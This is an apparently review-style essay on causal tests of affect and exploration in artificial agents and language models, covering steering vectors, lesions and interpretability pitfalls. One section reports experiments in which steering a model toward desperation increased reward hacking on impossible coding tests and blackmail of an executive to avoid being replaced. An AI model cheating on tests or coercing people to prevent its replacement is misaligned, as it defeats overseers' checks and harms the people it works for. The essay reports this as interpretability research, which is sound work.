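score = 2.0 × valence − 1.2 × arousal − 0.8 × N − 0.4 × |budget − target| + curiosity + progress − costs

The curiosity terms favour novelty and predicted changes in sensation, and the progress term applies only when the agent has a goal. In the baseline, the first four weights are zero.

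### Scanning and the scenic route

Sanyal let each version move freely for 200 steps in a grid with neutral textures and no rewards, but with curiosity active. All three versions saw about 136 to 140 different viewpoints (a position plus a direction of view). Sanyal also counted scans, defined as at least two turns on the spot within three steps. The affect version averaged 31.4 scans over 20 random seeds (95% interval 25.8 to 38.2), compared with about 0.9 for the versions without affect, with or without the loop.

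The affect version did not act at random, since the entropy of its actions was 1.29, compared with 1.99 for a random agent. It also did not stay in one place for long. It found new viewpoints at the same rate as the other versions, so many of its turns probably showed it something new. It seems to have explored in a different way, though not more, by looking around from each position where the other versions moved on.

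The second test measured how much novelty affected the agent's choice between two equally safe routes, one scenic and one dull. Sanyal made one or both routes familiar through scripted visits, then let the agent choose, with a bonus for novelty. Agents without affect chose the scenic route 7 percentage points more often when only the dull route was familiar than when only the scenic route was familiar (95% interval −2 to 16). For agents with affect, the difference was 1 point (0 to 3).

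Sanyal describes the versions without affect as sensitive to novelty, but their interval includes zero. If the two estimates are independent, the 6-point gap between them is about 1.3 standard errors (p ≈ 0.2). The experiment therefore doesn't establish that affect reduced the influence of novelty.

The affect version's score also explains its steady preference. Where the routes split, it predicted a valence of 0.91 and an arousal of 0.24 for the scenic turn, and a valence of 0.88 and an arousal of 0.32 for the dull one. These differences give the scenic route a lead of 2.0 × 0.03 + 1.2 × 0.08, or about 0.16 points, before novelty is counted. Sanyal acknowledges that the preference is "value-shaped". Choosing a pleasant route regardless of how familiar it is looks more like exploitation than exploration.

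### What the lesion tested

In a separate test, Sanyal disabled the loop's feedback and running average at the third step of an episode, then added up N over the next 150 steps. Compared with a sham lesion, the total fell by 20.3% in the loop version and 27.9% in the affect version. It did not change in the baseline, which has no loop to disable.

These percentages probably understate the lesion's effect. They imply that after the lesion, N averaged about 0.50 per step in the loop version and 0.48 in the affect version. The constant b adds 0.5 at every step whatever the agent senses, so the lesion may have removed nearly everything the loop added.

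This is good evidence that the loop prolongs the sensory signal, but Sanyal did not count scans after the lesion. Other results suggest that a prolonged signal is not enough to change behaviour. The loop version has a prolonged signal but hardly ever scans. In another test, Sanyal exposed the agent to a hazard for one step, removed the hazard, held the agent in a safe place, and recorded the actions it planned. The sensation persisted more in the loop version than in the affect version (0.24 against 0.15), but the affect version kept planning to turn for about 90 steps, compared with 5 for the loop version.

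The evidence that affect causes scanning is a comparison between separately built versions, which differ in several ways:

- The affect version includes valence, arousal and the body budget in its action score.
- It can register pleasant input, which the other versions replace with zero.
- Its affect signal can change the strength of the loop's feedback.
- High arousal adds a penalty for moving forward.

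The second difference probably matters little in a grid with neutral textures. The penalty is a bigger problem because it could produce scans even if the agent has no tendency to seek information. Suppose moving forward scores 0.50 and turning scores 0.45. A penalty of 0.10 on moving forward makes turning the better choice, and two turns in a row count as a scan. Arousal would still cause these scans, but only by discouraging movement. Sanyal interprets turns on the spot as investigation during play but as caution after a hazard.

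The affect version also avoided danger better. When the agents had to reach a goal in a grid with hazards, it succeeded 99% of the time and touched 0.26 hazards on average. The loop version succeeded 72% of the time and touched 2.45, and the baseline succeeded 50% of the time and touched 14.30. General damage to the agent therefore cannot explain the scanning, but the affect signal also influences behavior other than exploration.

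The comparison also lacks a version with affect but no loop, so it cannot show whether scanning needs both. Sanyal could test this by disabling the loop in the affect version during play.

### Is the lesion circular?

Sanyal raises the obvious objection that the loop exists to make sensation persist, so lesioning it naturally makes sensation persist less. Sanyal replies that the lesion mainly checks that the program works as intended and that the persistence doesn't come from some other part. The more important finding, according to Sanyal, is that sensation can persist without producing scanning or a stable preference for the scenic route.

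The first part of this reply is reasonable. The second is only partly convincing, because the design also determines much of the dissociation. Valence and arousal affect actions because Sanyal put them in the action score, and a version without them cannot use them. But it is not obvious from the formulas that adding affect would produce 31 scans without changing the number of viewpoints. It might instead have made the agent stay still or see less of the grid.

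A lesion in a designed agent is therefore most informative when the designer could not have predicted the result from the wiring. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, reports both predictable and unpredictable results. Phua's agents learned by imitating a program that solved the tasks. In one task, an agent identified a faint cue and stated its confidence. Removing its self-model, a module that summarises the agent's internal state, barely changed its accuracy (88.5% to 88.2%). But the chance that a correct answer received higher confidence than an incorrect one fell from 92% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

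This is a clear dissociation, but the agent's design made it almost certain, because the part that reports confidence receives input only from the self-model, while the part that chooses actions bypasses the self-model. Phua calls the result a double dissociation, but that would also require a lesion that harms accuracy and spares confidence, which the experiment did not find.

Phua also reduced the capacity of a shared memory, called the workspace, in a task where agents had to remember and report two cues. Agents reported both correctly in 99.5% of episodes with four memory slots, 28.1% with two and 0% with none. Failure with no slots was inevitable, because the cues could reach the rest of the agent only through this memory. The result with two slots is more surprising, since two slots might seem enough for two cues.

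In a third experiment, noise 4% as large as the normal signal in the workspace cut the accuracy of agents without a self-model to 75%. Agents with a self-model stayed above 80% even when the noise was half as large as the signal. They were still robust when Phua turned off the self-model and let actions depend directly on the workspace. Phua concluded that the robustness came from something broader in how these agents were built or trained. Without this lesion, the results would have suggested that the self-model was filtering out the noise.

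### The missing experiment

To test whether affect drives scanning, researchers would need to change valence and arousal during play and count scans. Sanyal (2026) later ran this kind of test on a different behaviour in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, giving a similar agent one item of food and a hungry partner. The agent's distress was its own energy shortage plus λ times its partner's, and this distress affected its valence and arousal.

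When λ was 0, passing the food to the partner scored 0.40 points less than eating it. At 0.95, passing scored 0.08 points more, and the valence term accounted for most of the change. The agent still passed the food after a sham lesion. It stopped when Sanyal disconnected the partner's distress or replaced the partner's energy level with an incorrect one. The replacement is the more useful control because the agent still receives a signal.

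Disconnecting the partner's distress was bound to stop the helping, because the agent had no other reason to help. The results were less predictable in a corridor task, where the agent had to fetch the food and carry it to the partner. The agent helped at every tested λ from 0.25 upwards when living and moving used little energy, but at no tested λ when they used more.

The scanning experiment could use the existing affect version and the following changes, each in a separate set of runs.

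| Change during play | What a large drop in scans would suggest |
|---|---|
| Give all possible actions the same predicted valence and arousal in the score | Differences in predicted affect make the agent scan |
| Remove only the arousal penalty for moving forward | Scanning is mostly reluctance to move |
| Replay valence and arousal predictions recorded in another episode | Scanning depends on affect that matches the agent's surroundings |
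| Disable the loop but keep affect | Scanning also needs prolonged sensation |

As a sham control, the researchers would overwrite each value with the one already there, which should leave the count at about 31. In the first test, they should leave the penalty and the loop's feedback alone so that only the score changes. The level at which they freeze valence and arousal would then not matter, because adding the same number to every action's score does not change which action scores highest. To compare the effects of high and low arousal, they would need to vary the level that enters the penalty or the feedback.

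*Not all uncertainty is alike* includes a similar experiment on a simulated bandit player. The normal player estimates both how noisy the payoffs are and how quickly their averages drift. Fixing the noise estimate at its starting value made the player mistake noise for drift, and it explored noisy arms 2.6 times as often. But the fixed estimate also changed which arms the player sampled, and so how uncertain it later became. When the study held that uncertainty constant to isolate the direct effect, more noise made the altered player value exploration more, while it made the normal player value exploration less.

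Freezing affect could have similar indirect effects, because an agent that turns less will reach different places and sense different things. Researchers could separate these from the direct effect by saving the agent's complete state at many moments during normal play. From each saved state, they would calculate its next action with affect intact and with affect frozen. Any difference would be a direct effect, because both copies would have had the same experience up to that point.

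They should also record how often a turn reveals a new view. If the agent scans to gather information, it should turn mostly in places where it hasn't yet looked in every direction. If arousal only discourages forward movement, the agent should keep turning even after it has seen every view.

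## Emotion prompts and emotion vectors in language models

Language models have no built-in affect signal like the one in Sanyal's agent, but researchers can trigger emotion-like patterns in them by giving them emotional text or by changing their activations directly. An early experiment with emotional text measured exploration but could not isolate an internal state. Changing activations isolates a state much better, but the main experiments that do this measure behaviour other than exploration.

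### Anxious and happy prompts in a bandit task

In April 2023, the first version of *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues, 2023) reported a bandit experiment on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers placed a short text before the task to set an emotional tone, using three texts each for anxiety, happiness and a neutral mood. The model played 200 games of ten choices with each text. It exploited more after the happy texts than after the anxious ones, and did less random and less directed exploration.

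The original title ended with the words "increases exploration and bias". The revised paper drops the word "exploration", the bandit task and the happy condition, so it neither confirms nor retracts the exploration result. Coda-Forno and colleagues gave an anxiety questionnaire to twelve models, then tested for social bias in the six that answered consistently. One bias question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi and asks who was uncomfortable with the phone, and the unbiased answer is that nobody can tell.

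### Why emotional text does not isolate a state

Anxious and happy texts differ in wording and subject matter as well as emotion, and any of these differences could change a model's choices. In the revised study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the texts in answer to requests such as "Tell me something that makes you feel a little anxious". Of the ten answers to that request, six mention new situations, the unknown or uncertainty. The neutral texts are about facts, such as the invention of the chocolate chip cookie. A model that has just read about the unknown might explore slot machines differently because of the topic, whether or not it is in anything like an anxious state.

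The questionnaire cannot settle this. The model rates how often each of 21 statements applies, such as "I feel agonized over my problems". To check that the anxious texts worked, the researchers put them directly before these statements. After a paragraph describing constant dread, "often" is a likely continuation. The text could therefore be a common cause, raising the anxiety score and changing the model's choices by separate routes.

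After allowing for questionnaire scores, the researchers found that anxious and neutral texts both made biased answers more likely than no text did, and by similar amounts (0.62 and 0.71 on the log-odds scale). Higher anxiety scores went with a further small increase in bias (0.08, p = 0.02). If the researchers had compared anxious texts only with no text, they would have attributed the first increase to anxiety, although neutral texts, such as a paragraph about Antarctica, can also produce it.

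The further increase in bias with the anxiety score appeared in four of the six models, but not in GPT-4 or Claude-1. GPT-4's training data had included the bias test, which might explain why its bias did not rise.

### Counting prompts instead of games

The 2023 bandit experiment had 1,800 games but only nine texts. The researchers set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model give the same reply whenever it sees the same prompt, so games with the same text differed only because their payoffs did. Playing more games with one text gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves after that text, but does not show how it would behave after a different anxious text.

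Suppose that average exploration rates vary between texts for the same emotion with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and that rates in individual games vary around each text's average with a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the difference between two emotions is then

SE = √(2 × (4²/texts per emotion + 20²/games per emotion))

| Texts per emotion | Games per text | Games per emotion | Standard error |
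|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 600 | 3.5 points |
| 3 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 3.3 points |
| 30 | 20 | 600 | 1.5 points |

Running ten times as many games barely reduces the standard error, while spreading the original 600 games over 30 texts cuts it by more than half. A researcher who treated all 600 games as independent would calculate a standard error of about 1.2 points. A 5-point difference between anxious and happy texts would then appear to be more than four standard errors, when it is really about 1.4.

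A simple shuffling test has the same problem, because there are only 20 ways to divide six texts into two groups of three. Even if all three anxious texts led to more exploration than all three happy ones, 2 of the 20 divisions would be that extreme in one direction or the other, so the p-value could not fall below 0.10.

Witte, Thalmann and Schulz found a trade-off between the fitted weights used to measure exploration. This trade-off can produce a pattern of more exploitation and less random exploration, so the two changes may not be separate findings.

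### Mood induction and anxiety in people

Psychologists also try to induce emotions in people, for example by asking them to recall an emotional event from their own lives. This has some of the same weaknesses, because a frightening memory has content as well as an emotional tone, and participants may guess what the researcher expects. But each participant recalls a different memory, so the result depends less on the details of any one memory. Researchers can also check the effect with measures that do not depend on language, such as heart rate.

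The research on anxiety and exploration that Coda-Forno and colleagues cite supports no clear prediction for GPT-3.5. In 2022, Fan, Gershman and Phelps linked somatic anxiety (a tendency towards bodily symptoms such as a racing heart) to less directed exploration and to underestimating uncertainty. In 2024, Witte, Wise, Huys and Schulz described worry as a "catalyst for exploratory behavior". GPT-3.5 explored more after anxious texts than after happy ones. This fits the finding on worry but is the opposite of what the somatic result would suggest. Somatic anxiety in the 2022 study was a lasting trait, so even in people it is a poor guide to the effects of a briefly induced mood.

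### Building emotion vectors

Measuring a language model's activations is the closest equivalent to monitoring its heart rate. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used emotion vectors to take such measurements in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their company, Anthropic. They then used the same vectors to steer the model.

1. They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless".
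2. For each emotion, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 stories in all. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so that the stories conveyed the emotion through events and behaviour.
3. The researchers recorded the model's activations on each story and averaged them from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear.
4. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions, which removed whatever the stories had in common.
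5. They measured activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the directions that accounted for half of the variation there. They removed these directions from every emotion vector.

If m(e) is the average for one emotion, m is the average across emotions, and each p is one of the neutral directions scaled to length one, the last two steps are

raw v = m(e) − m

clean v = raw v − Σ (raw v · p) p

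For example, if a raw vector is (2, 1) and neutral dialogues vary mostly in the second number, cleaning sets that number to zero and leaves (2, 0). This makes a vector for "desperate" less likely to partly represent something unrelated to emotion, although the researchers think some confounds probably remain.

They also tested whether the vectors respond to meaning or only to wording. In one test, a user reported taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol, and the researchers changed only the number of milligrams, which allowed a closer comparison than two emotional texts on different subjects would. Activity along the "afraid" vector rose as the dose became dangerous.

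The vectors track the emotion most relevant to the next few words and do not seem to represent a lasting mood. That emotion may belong to the user, the assistant or a character in a story. The model can still carry emotional information through a conversation by attending to earlier tokens. But steering it by the same amount at every token adds a constant emotional signal, which the researchers did not find in its normal activity.

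### Steering stated preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues first tested whether the vectors affected what the model said it preferred. They listed 64 activities, ranging from explaining science to helping someone commit fraud, and asked the model to choose between every pair in both orders. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Scores tended to be higher for activities that activated the "blissful" vector more (r = 0.71) and lower for those that activated the "hostile" vector more (r = −0.74).

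They then split the activities into two equal groups and steered the model only on the words describing activities in one group, adding a vector half the average size of the model's activations. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, a 212-point gain for one would make the model choose it 77% of the time, and a 303-point loss would make the model choose it 15% of the time.

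Across 35 emotion vectors, the correlation between a vector's activity and the original scores predicted the effect of steering with it (r = 0.85). The researchers applied every vector at the same strength, so strength alone cannot explain why some raised scores and others lowered them. However, the 35 results are not independent confirmations, because how pleasant an emotion is largely predicted how its vector correlated with preferences (r = 0.76). A single dimension from unpleasant to pleasant could therefore account for much of the pattern.

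Steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers, although the correlations with preference were about equally strong throughout the network. As with the object-counting network that Huang and Chang studied, the researchers could not have learned where to intervene from the correlations alone.

Some of the change in scores may also have come from the model losing track of what it was choosing, rather than from a change in its state. The researchers asked the model to describe defrauding elderly people while they steered it with "blissful". At a strength of 0.3, it called this "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength used in the preference test, its reply was about making someone's day brighter and no longer mentioned fraud.

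Stating a preference is different from exploring, which means choosing an uncertain option in order to learn about it. The model gave up no reward and learned nothing from its answers, even when it gave high ratings to activities that sound exploratory. For example, learning about entirely new topics scored 2,038, where the activities' scores ranged from 521 to 2,885.

### Steering reward hacking and blackmail

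The study's third part used weaker pushes and tested a more consequential behaviour, reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model could report this or cheat, for example by writing code that worked only on the test cases.

The model cheated in about 5% of attempts when the researchers pushed its activations away from "desperate" by a tenth of their average size, and in about 70% when they pushed equally far towards it. The "calm" vector had the opposite effect, with cheating in about 65% of attempts when they pushed away from "calm" and 10% when they pushed towards it. Most of the seven tasks showed the same pattern, which is more informative than the number of attempts, for the same reason that texts count for more than games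 in the bandit experiment.

The researchers also reported results for single scenarios at half that strength. In the blackmail scenario, the model played an office assistant that learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair.

| Behaviour | Vector | Pushed down | Not steered | Pushed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on a task to add up a list | Desperate | 0% | 30% | 100% |
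| Cheating on a task to add up a list | Calm | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Blackmail | Desperate | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Blackmail | Calm | 66% | 22% | 0% |

These results are good evidence that activity along the vectors can cause the behaviour. Steering towards "desperate" produced more of it, and steering away from "desperate" removed behaviour that the model otherwise showed. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so neither unpleasantness nor steering in itself explains the effect of "desperate".

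Counting only blackmail could still mislead, since the rate could fall while the model's behaviour became more extreme. When the researchers pushed "calm" down at the higher strength, the model often emailed the whole company about the affair. This did not count as blackmail because the message gave the executive no chance to give in.

Reward hacking is not exploration either, although a model may have to explore to find a hack. In the list task, one test required the model to add up 100,000 numbers faster than the programming language allowed. In one example without steering, the model tried several methods and then accepted that the test was too strict. In another, where it was steered towards "desperate", it examined the test cases, noticed that most lists had evenly spaced numbers, and used a shortcut that would fail on other lists. The model searched for alternatives in both examples,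 so the rate of cheating reflects which solutions it was willing to accept rather than how much it searched.

Researchers could measure exploration better from the same transcripts by counting how many different methods the model tried and how often it inspected the tests before it cheated or gave up. If desperation drives exploration, steering the model towards desperation should increase those counts even in attempts where it doesn't cheat.

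### A replication in which steering reversed

In *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, Hong (2026) repeated the first part of the Anthropic study on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, using the same 171 emotions and the same number of stories. In 9 of 12 short scenarios that implied an emotion without naming it, the intended vector was the best match. The correlations also replicated well. Activity along the "content" vector correlated with the model's preferences at 0.70, almost the same as for the "blissful" vector in Claude.

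The steering result did not replicate. Steering activities towards "content" lowered their scores by 4.6 points on average. Across 35 vectors, the correlation between a vector's link to preference and its steering effect was −0.962, so steering with vectors associated with higher scores tended to lower scores. Hong attributes this to positive emotions making Llama reject unsafe activities more strongly, which pulled down the average.

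That might explain the direction, but the effect is also very small. Llama's scores covered a range 3.6 times narrower than Claude's, so a change equivalent to Claude's 212 points would be about 59 points, roughly 13 times the observed change. The correlation of −0.962 makes the result look stronger than it is, because a correlation measures how consistent a pattern is, not how large it is. Hong also steered with the 35 vectors that correlated most strongly with preference, whether positively or negatively. Such vectors tend to form two separate groups, and even a tiny difference between two groups can produce a correlation close to −1.

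Hong may have steered too late in the network to affect the model's choices. Hong steered at a single layer about two-thirds of the way through, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues steered preferences at several middle layers and found strong effects only there. Repeating the test across Llama's middle layers would show whether the two models differ. Until then, the replication is evidence that emotion vectors correlate with preferences in another model, but not that they cause those preferences.

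### Emotion steering in agents

Two other studies from 2026 steered emotion in models that made plans or played games. Neither measured exploration directly, but one recorded something close to it.

In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B, an open model, along valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control). They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that changed when a prompt assigned the model a different emotion. They then built an agent that made a plan, decided whether to revise it, and carried it out.

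The agent replanned least at moderately high valence and arousal. Compared with a neutral setting, replanning fell by 23.2% at a valence of +6 and by 46.0% at an arousal of +3, on scales from −10 to 10. Towards the extremes, replanning became more frequent and success rates fell, so strong steering may have damaged the agent's planning. That could explain the U shape, which may look like the one that adaptive gain theory predicts for noradrenaline and random choice.

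Replanning is an ambiguous measure of exploration even without such damage, because an agent may drop a plan either to try something more informative or because the plan was bad. Steering also changed the quality of the plans. Steering toward positive dominance produced 79.8% more workable plans and 37.6% less replanning than steering toward negative dominance, as we would expect if better plans need fewer revisions. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give every version of the agent the same initial plan and steer only the part that decides whether to keep it.

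Sun and colleagues ran a sham control only on a logic test. When they replaced the emotion features with random ones, the variation in scores across valence settings dropped from 34.1% to 3.4%. This supports the choice of features for logic problems but does not show that random features would not affect replanning.

A larger study suggests that they might not. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) steered 23 small models with vectors for six emotions while the models played seven kinds of strategic game, such as the prisoner's dilemma. They measured how far each choice moved from the unsteered one, as a fraction of the possible range. They also measured how far it moved in the direction predicted by research on people, counting movement the other way as negative. The table shows averages for four of the models when they reasoned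 in writing before choosing.

| Model | Distance moved, emotion vectors | Distance moved, random vectors | Predicted direction, emotion vectors | Predicted direction, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.283 | 0.291 | 0.067 | 0.004 |
| Zamba2 2.7B | 0.329 | 0.336 | 0.062 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.154 | 0.161 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.246 | 0.252 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

Random vectors changed the models' choices as much as emotion vectors did. Emotion vectors differed only in the direction in which they changed choices, and only in some models. A researcher who counted any changed choice as exploration would have concluded that emotion made all four models explore, even though random vectors would have given the same result.

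The random-vector figures need checking. When the models wrote out their reasoning, random vectors moved choices slightly further than emotion vectors in all 23 models, and the gap was always between 0.005 and 0.008. Separate experiments on such different models would normally produce more varied gaps.

The contrast with the logic test may come from what the two studies measured. A test score can stay the same while many individual answers change, if equal numbers become right and become wrong. Lin and colleagues compared individual choices, which would reveal such changes.

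They also checked whether steering made models report the intended emotion, and fear was among the hardest to induce. When they steered Qwen2.5 models one layer at a time, "fear" became the most likely answer at only 7 of 88 layers even at the most effective strength, compared with 29 for anger. If the fear vector barely induces fear, a null result from steering with it would be weak evidence that anxiety doesn't affect exploration.

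### Testing whether a state carries the effect of a prompt

Combining emotional text with control of the model's activations would address the main weakness of the 2023 experiment. To test whether anxious texts increase directed exploration, the model could play a written version of the Horizon Task after reading one of many anxious or happy texts, matched for subject and length.

The researchers would then repeat the games while removing the part of the model's activations along the "anxious" vector. They would need to remove it at every token, including those of the emotional text, because the model could otherwise recover the information from earlier tokens. If the texts affect exploration through the anxious state, this should shrink the difference in exploration between anxious and happy texts. Removing an unrelated direction along which the activations normally vary just as much should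 not. If the difference remains after they remove the anxious direction, the texts probably affect exploration through their subject matter or through a state that the vector does not capture.

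## How interventions mislead, and how to build a sound test

A researcher can change an internal state, see exploration change, and still be wrong about the cause. Most of the known errors come from studies of language, movement or perception, but they apply just as much to exploration. Researchers can guard against most of them when they design the test.

### Activations outside the normal range

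Researchers often build a steering vector by averaging a network's activations in each of two conditions and subtracting one average from the other. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy network to show that such a vector can produce the expected answer through a pathway the network never normally uses. The network passes four activations to three units. It answers "A" if the units' outputs add up to more than zero, and "B" otherwise. The table shows two natural examples of each class, then the B examples with the steering vector, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), added.

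| Example | Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

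Both steered examples now count as A. In the first, the whole effect comes through unit 3, which is inactive in every natural example. In the second, it comes through unit 1, as in a genuine A. A researcher who checked only the answers could not tell the two cases apart.

Grant and colleagues also examined three common methods in real networks, including adding an average difference and swapping a learned part of the state between runs. All three moved activations away from their natural distribution. For many purposes, this is harmless if the change doesn't affect later layers. But a change that does nothing in one context can alter the answer in another, so researchers need to test the same push in several contexts and check whether it activates units that are normally inactive. The strongest "blissful" push in the emotion study, which made Claude lose track of a request about fraud, may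 also have moved activations outside their normal range.

### Dormant pathways

Using values from a real run does not solve the problem if the researcher swaps only part of the state. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three units. When the input is x, the units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3. Unit 1 has no connection to the output and unit 2 is always zero, so unit 3 alone determines the output.

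Suppose a researcher swaps the state along a direction that mixes units 1 and 2 equally, copying from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This direction seems to be where the network stores its input, although the swap didn't change unit 3. The difference between the runs came from unit 1, but it affected the output through unit 2's connection, which the network never normally uses.

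Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, when it completed sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The right ending is the recipient's name. They trained a direction in one layer's units so that swapping along it would make the model favour the wrong name. The swap removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. When they deleted the part of the direction that does not reach later layers, which had no effect by itself, the effect fell to 13.5%. Swapping all the units in the layer strengthened that preference by 8%. A direction in the model's main stream of activations passed the same kind of check, with its effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

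Researchers disagree about how to interpret such cases. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in the three-unit network depend on the choice of axes, because rotating the axes can make the misleading direction look like the genuine one. They argue that this defence of the misleading direction is less plausible in GPT-2, where the rotation would have to mix separate components of the model.

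Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose a check that does not depend on settling this argument. They compare the effect of every learned direction with the effect of copying the whole state at the same place, which requires no training. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. By this arithmetic, the rest of the GPT-2 layer had an opposing effect of about 55 percentage points.

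The excess comes largely from how researchers train the direction. In one small model judging film reviews, a direction trained to make the opposite answer as likely as possible had three times the effect of replacing the entire review. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the input in fourteen models, which removed most of the excess at the last state before the output.

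The same check would work for exploration. Suppose copying the whole state from an exploring run raises exploration by 10 points, and a direction trained to maximise exploration raises it by 30. The extra 20 points come from training the direction and are not evidence that the network normally uses it to explore.

### Structure in random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers deliberately ran many tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar demonstration with a randomly weighted version of BERT, an older language model. Some of its activations correlated with whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, and a simple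 probe predicted this better than chance.

Correcting for the number of tests would remove the first result, but a probe can also succeed because even a random network passes on information about its input. Mikulik and colleagues suspected this was why they could recover bandit counts from untrained agents. A researcher who finds "uncertainty" in a trained agent should therefore repeat the whole analysis on copies with random weights. If the trained agent scores higher than all of 20 random copies, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

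Interventions also need an untrained agent as a baseline, because earlier work has found apparent causal explanations in random networks. If a flexible search can find a direction in an untrained agent's internal state that makes it visit more rooms, finding one in a trained agent is weak evidence of a learned drive to explore.

### Compensation

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer, which moves information between words, with that layer's output on other prompts, then measured how strongly each remaining layer supported the original answer.

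In their examples, a later attention layer supported the answer more strongly after the ablation, and other late layers that normally reduce support for the answer reduced it less. When a middle layer was ablated, these changes restored about 70% of the lost support. If a layer directly contributes 10 points of support, ablating it would therefore lower the total by only about 3. The developers trained the model without dropout, a method that randomly switches off units during training, so the compensation did not come from training with missing units.

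Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such compensation need not be a reaction to the loss. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the signal behind the verdict. They changed these core neurons by degrees and measured how much later components contributed to the right answer:

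contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is the dose, which is 1 when the core neuron has its normal value, −1 when it has its value for the opposite statement, and 0 halfway between. The constant "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the dose, and γ is the slope. Of the 81 later components tested, 52 had a clearly negative slope. These components had opposed the core signal all along, so weakening the signal also weakened their opposition. The study covers only one task, and other components may still switch on when something fails.

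Dose also matters in ablation, because two researchers who both "removed" a state could have changed it in very different ways. Suppose a neuron's activity is 6 for a true statement and 4 for the matching false one. Setting it to 5 removes the difference. Setting it to 0, a common form of ablation, gives a dose of −5, which takes the activity five times as far below the midpoint as the false statement does. For a neuron with values of 1 and −1, setting the activity to 0 would remove exactly the difference.

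To test for a backup, researchers can remove it along with the main component. *Methods matter* gives the example of two brain regions that can each trigger eye movements, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus. In animals, permanent damage to either region alone causes only a temporary deficit, while damage to both causes a lasting one. If ablating an exploration signal has little effect, the next experiment should ablate it together with whatever became more active in its absence.

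### Sudden and permanent silencing

The opposite error is to conclude that a behaviour needs a brain region because the behaviour fails when the region is suddenly silenced. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) temporarily silenced the motor cortex of rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, and a region called Nif in songbirds. Both the lever pressing and the song deteriorated badly, yet animals with permanent damage to these regions recovered fully without help. In *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing*, Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015) had found that rats needed motor cortex to learn the lever skill, but those that lost it after learning performed as well as before on their first day back in training.

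Sudden silencing deprives other regions of their usual input, and those regions may be the ones that produce the behaviour. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* explains the songbird result this way. The song recovered once a downstream region had adjusted its activity. But recovery could also mean that another region had taken over the lost region's function. Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, told Reardon (2015), in *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, that the brain works on several time scales, so any one manipulation may reveal only part of what a region does.

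The amount of tissue silenced matters as well as the timing. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* warns that silencing too much tissue can exaggerate a region's role, while sparing part of the region can hide its role.

A trained network with fixed weights cannot readjust over days, so a sudden ablation may permanently disturb its later layers. Researchers can reduce the disturbance by replacing a state with a typical value instead of zero. They can also train the damaged network a little further, but if exploration returns, the result is as ambiguous as recovery in an animal.

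### Signals that follow behaviour closely

How strongly a brain region's activity correlates with choice is a poor guide to what silencing that region will do. In 2016, Katz and colleagues recorded from two brain regions while monkeys judged the direction of moving dots. Activity in a parietal region closely followed the developing decision, but silencing that region had no measurable effect on the judgements. Activity in the middle temporal area, which processes motion, was only weakly related to the monkeys' choices, yet silencing it severely impaired their judgements.

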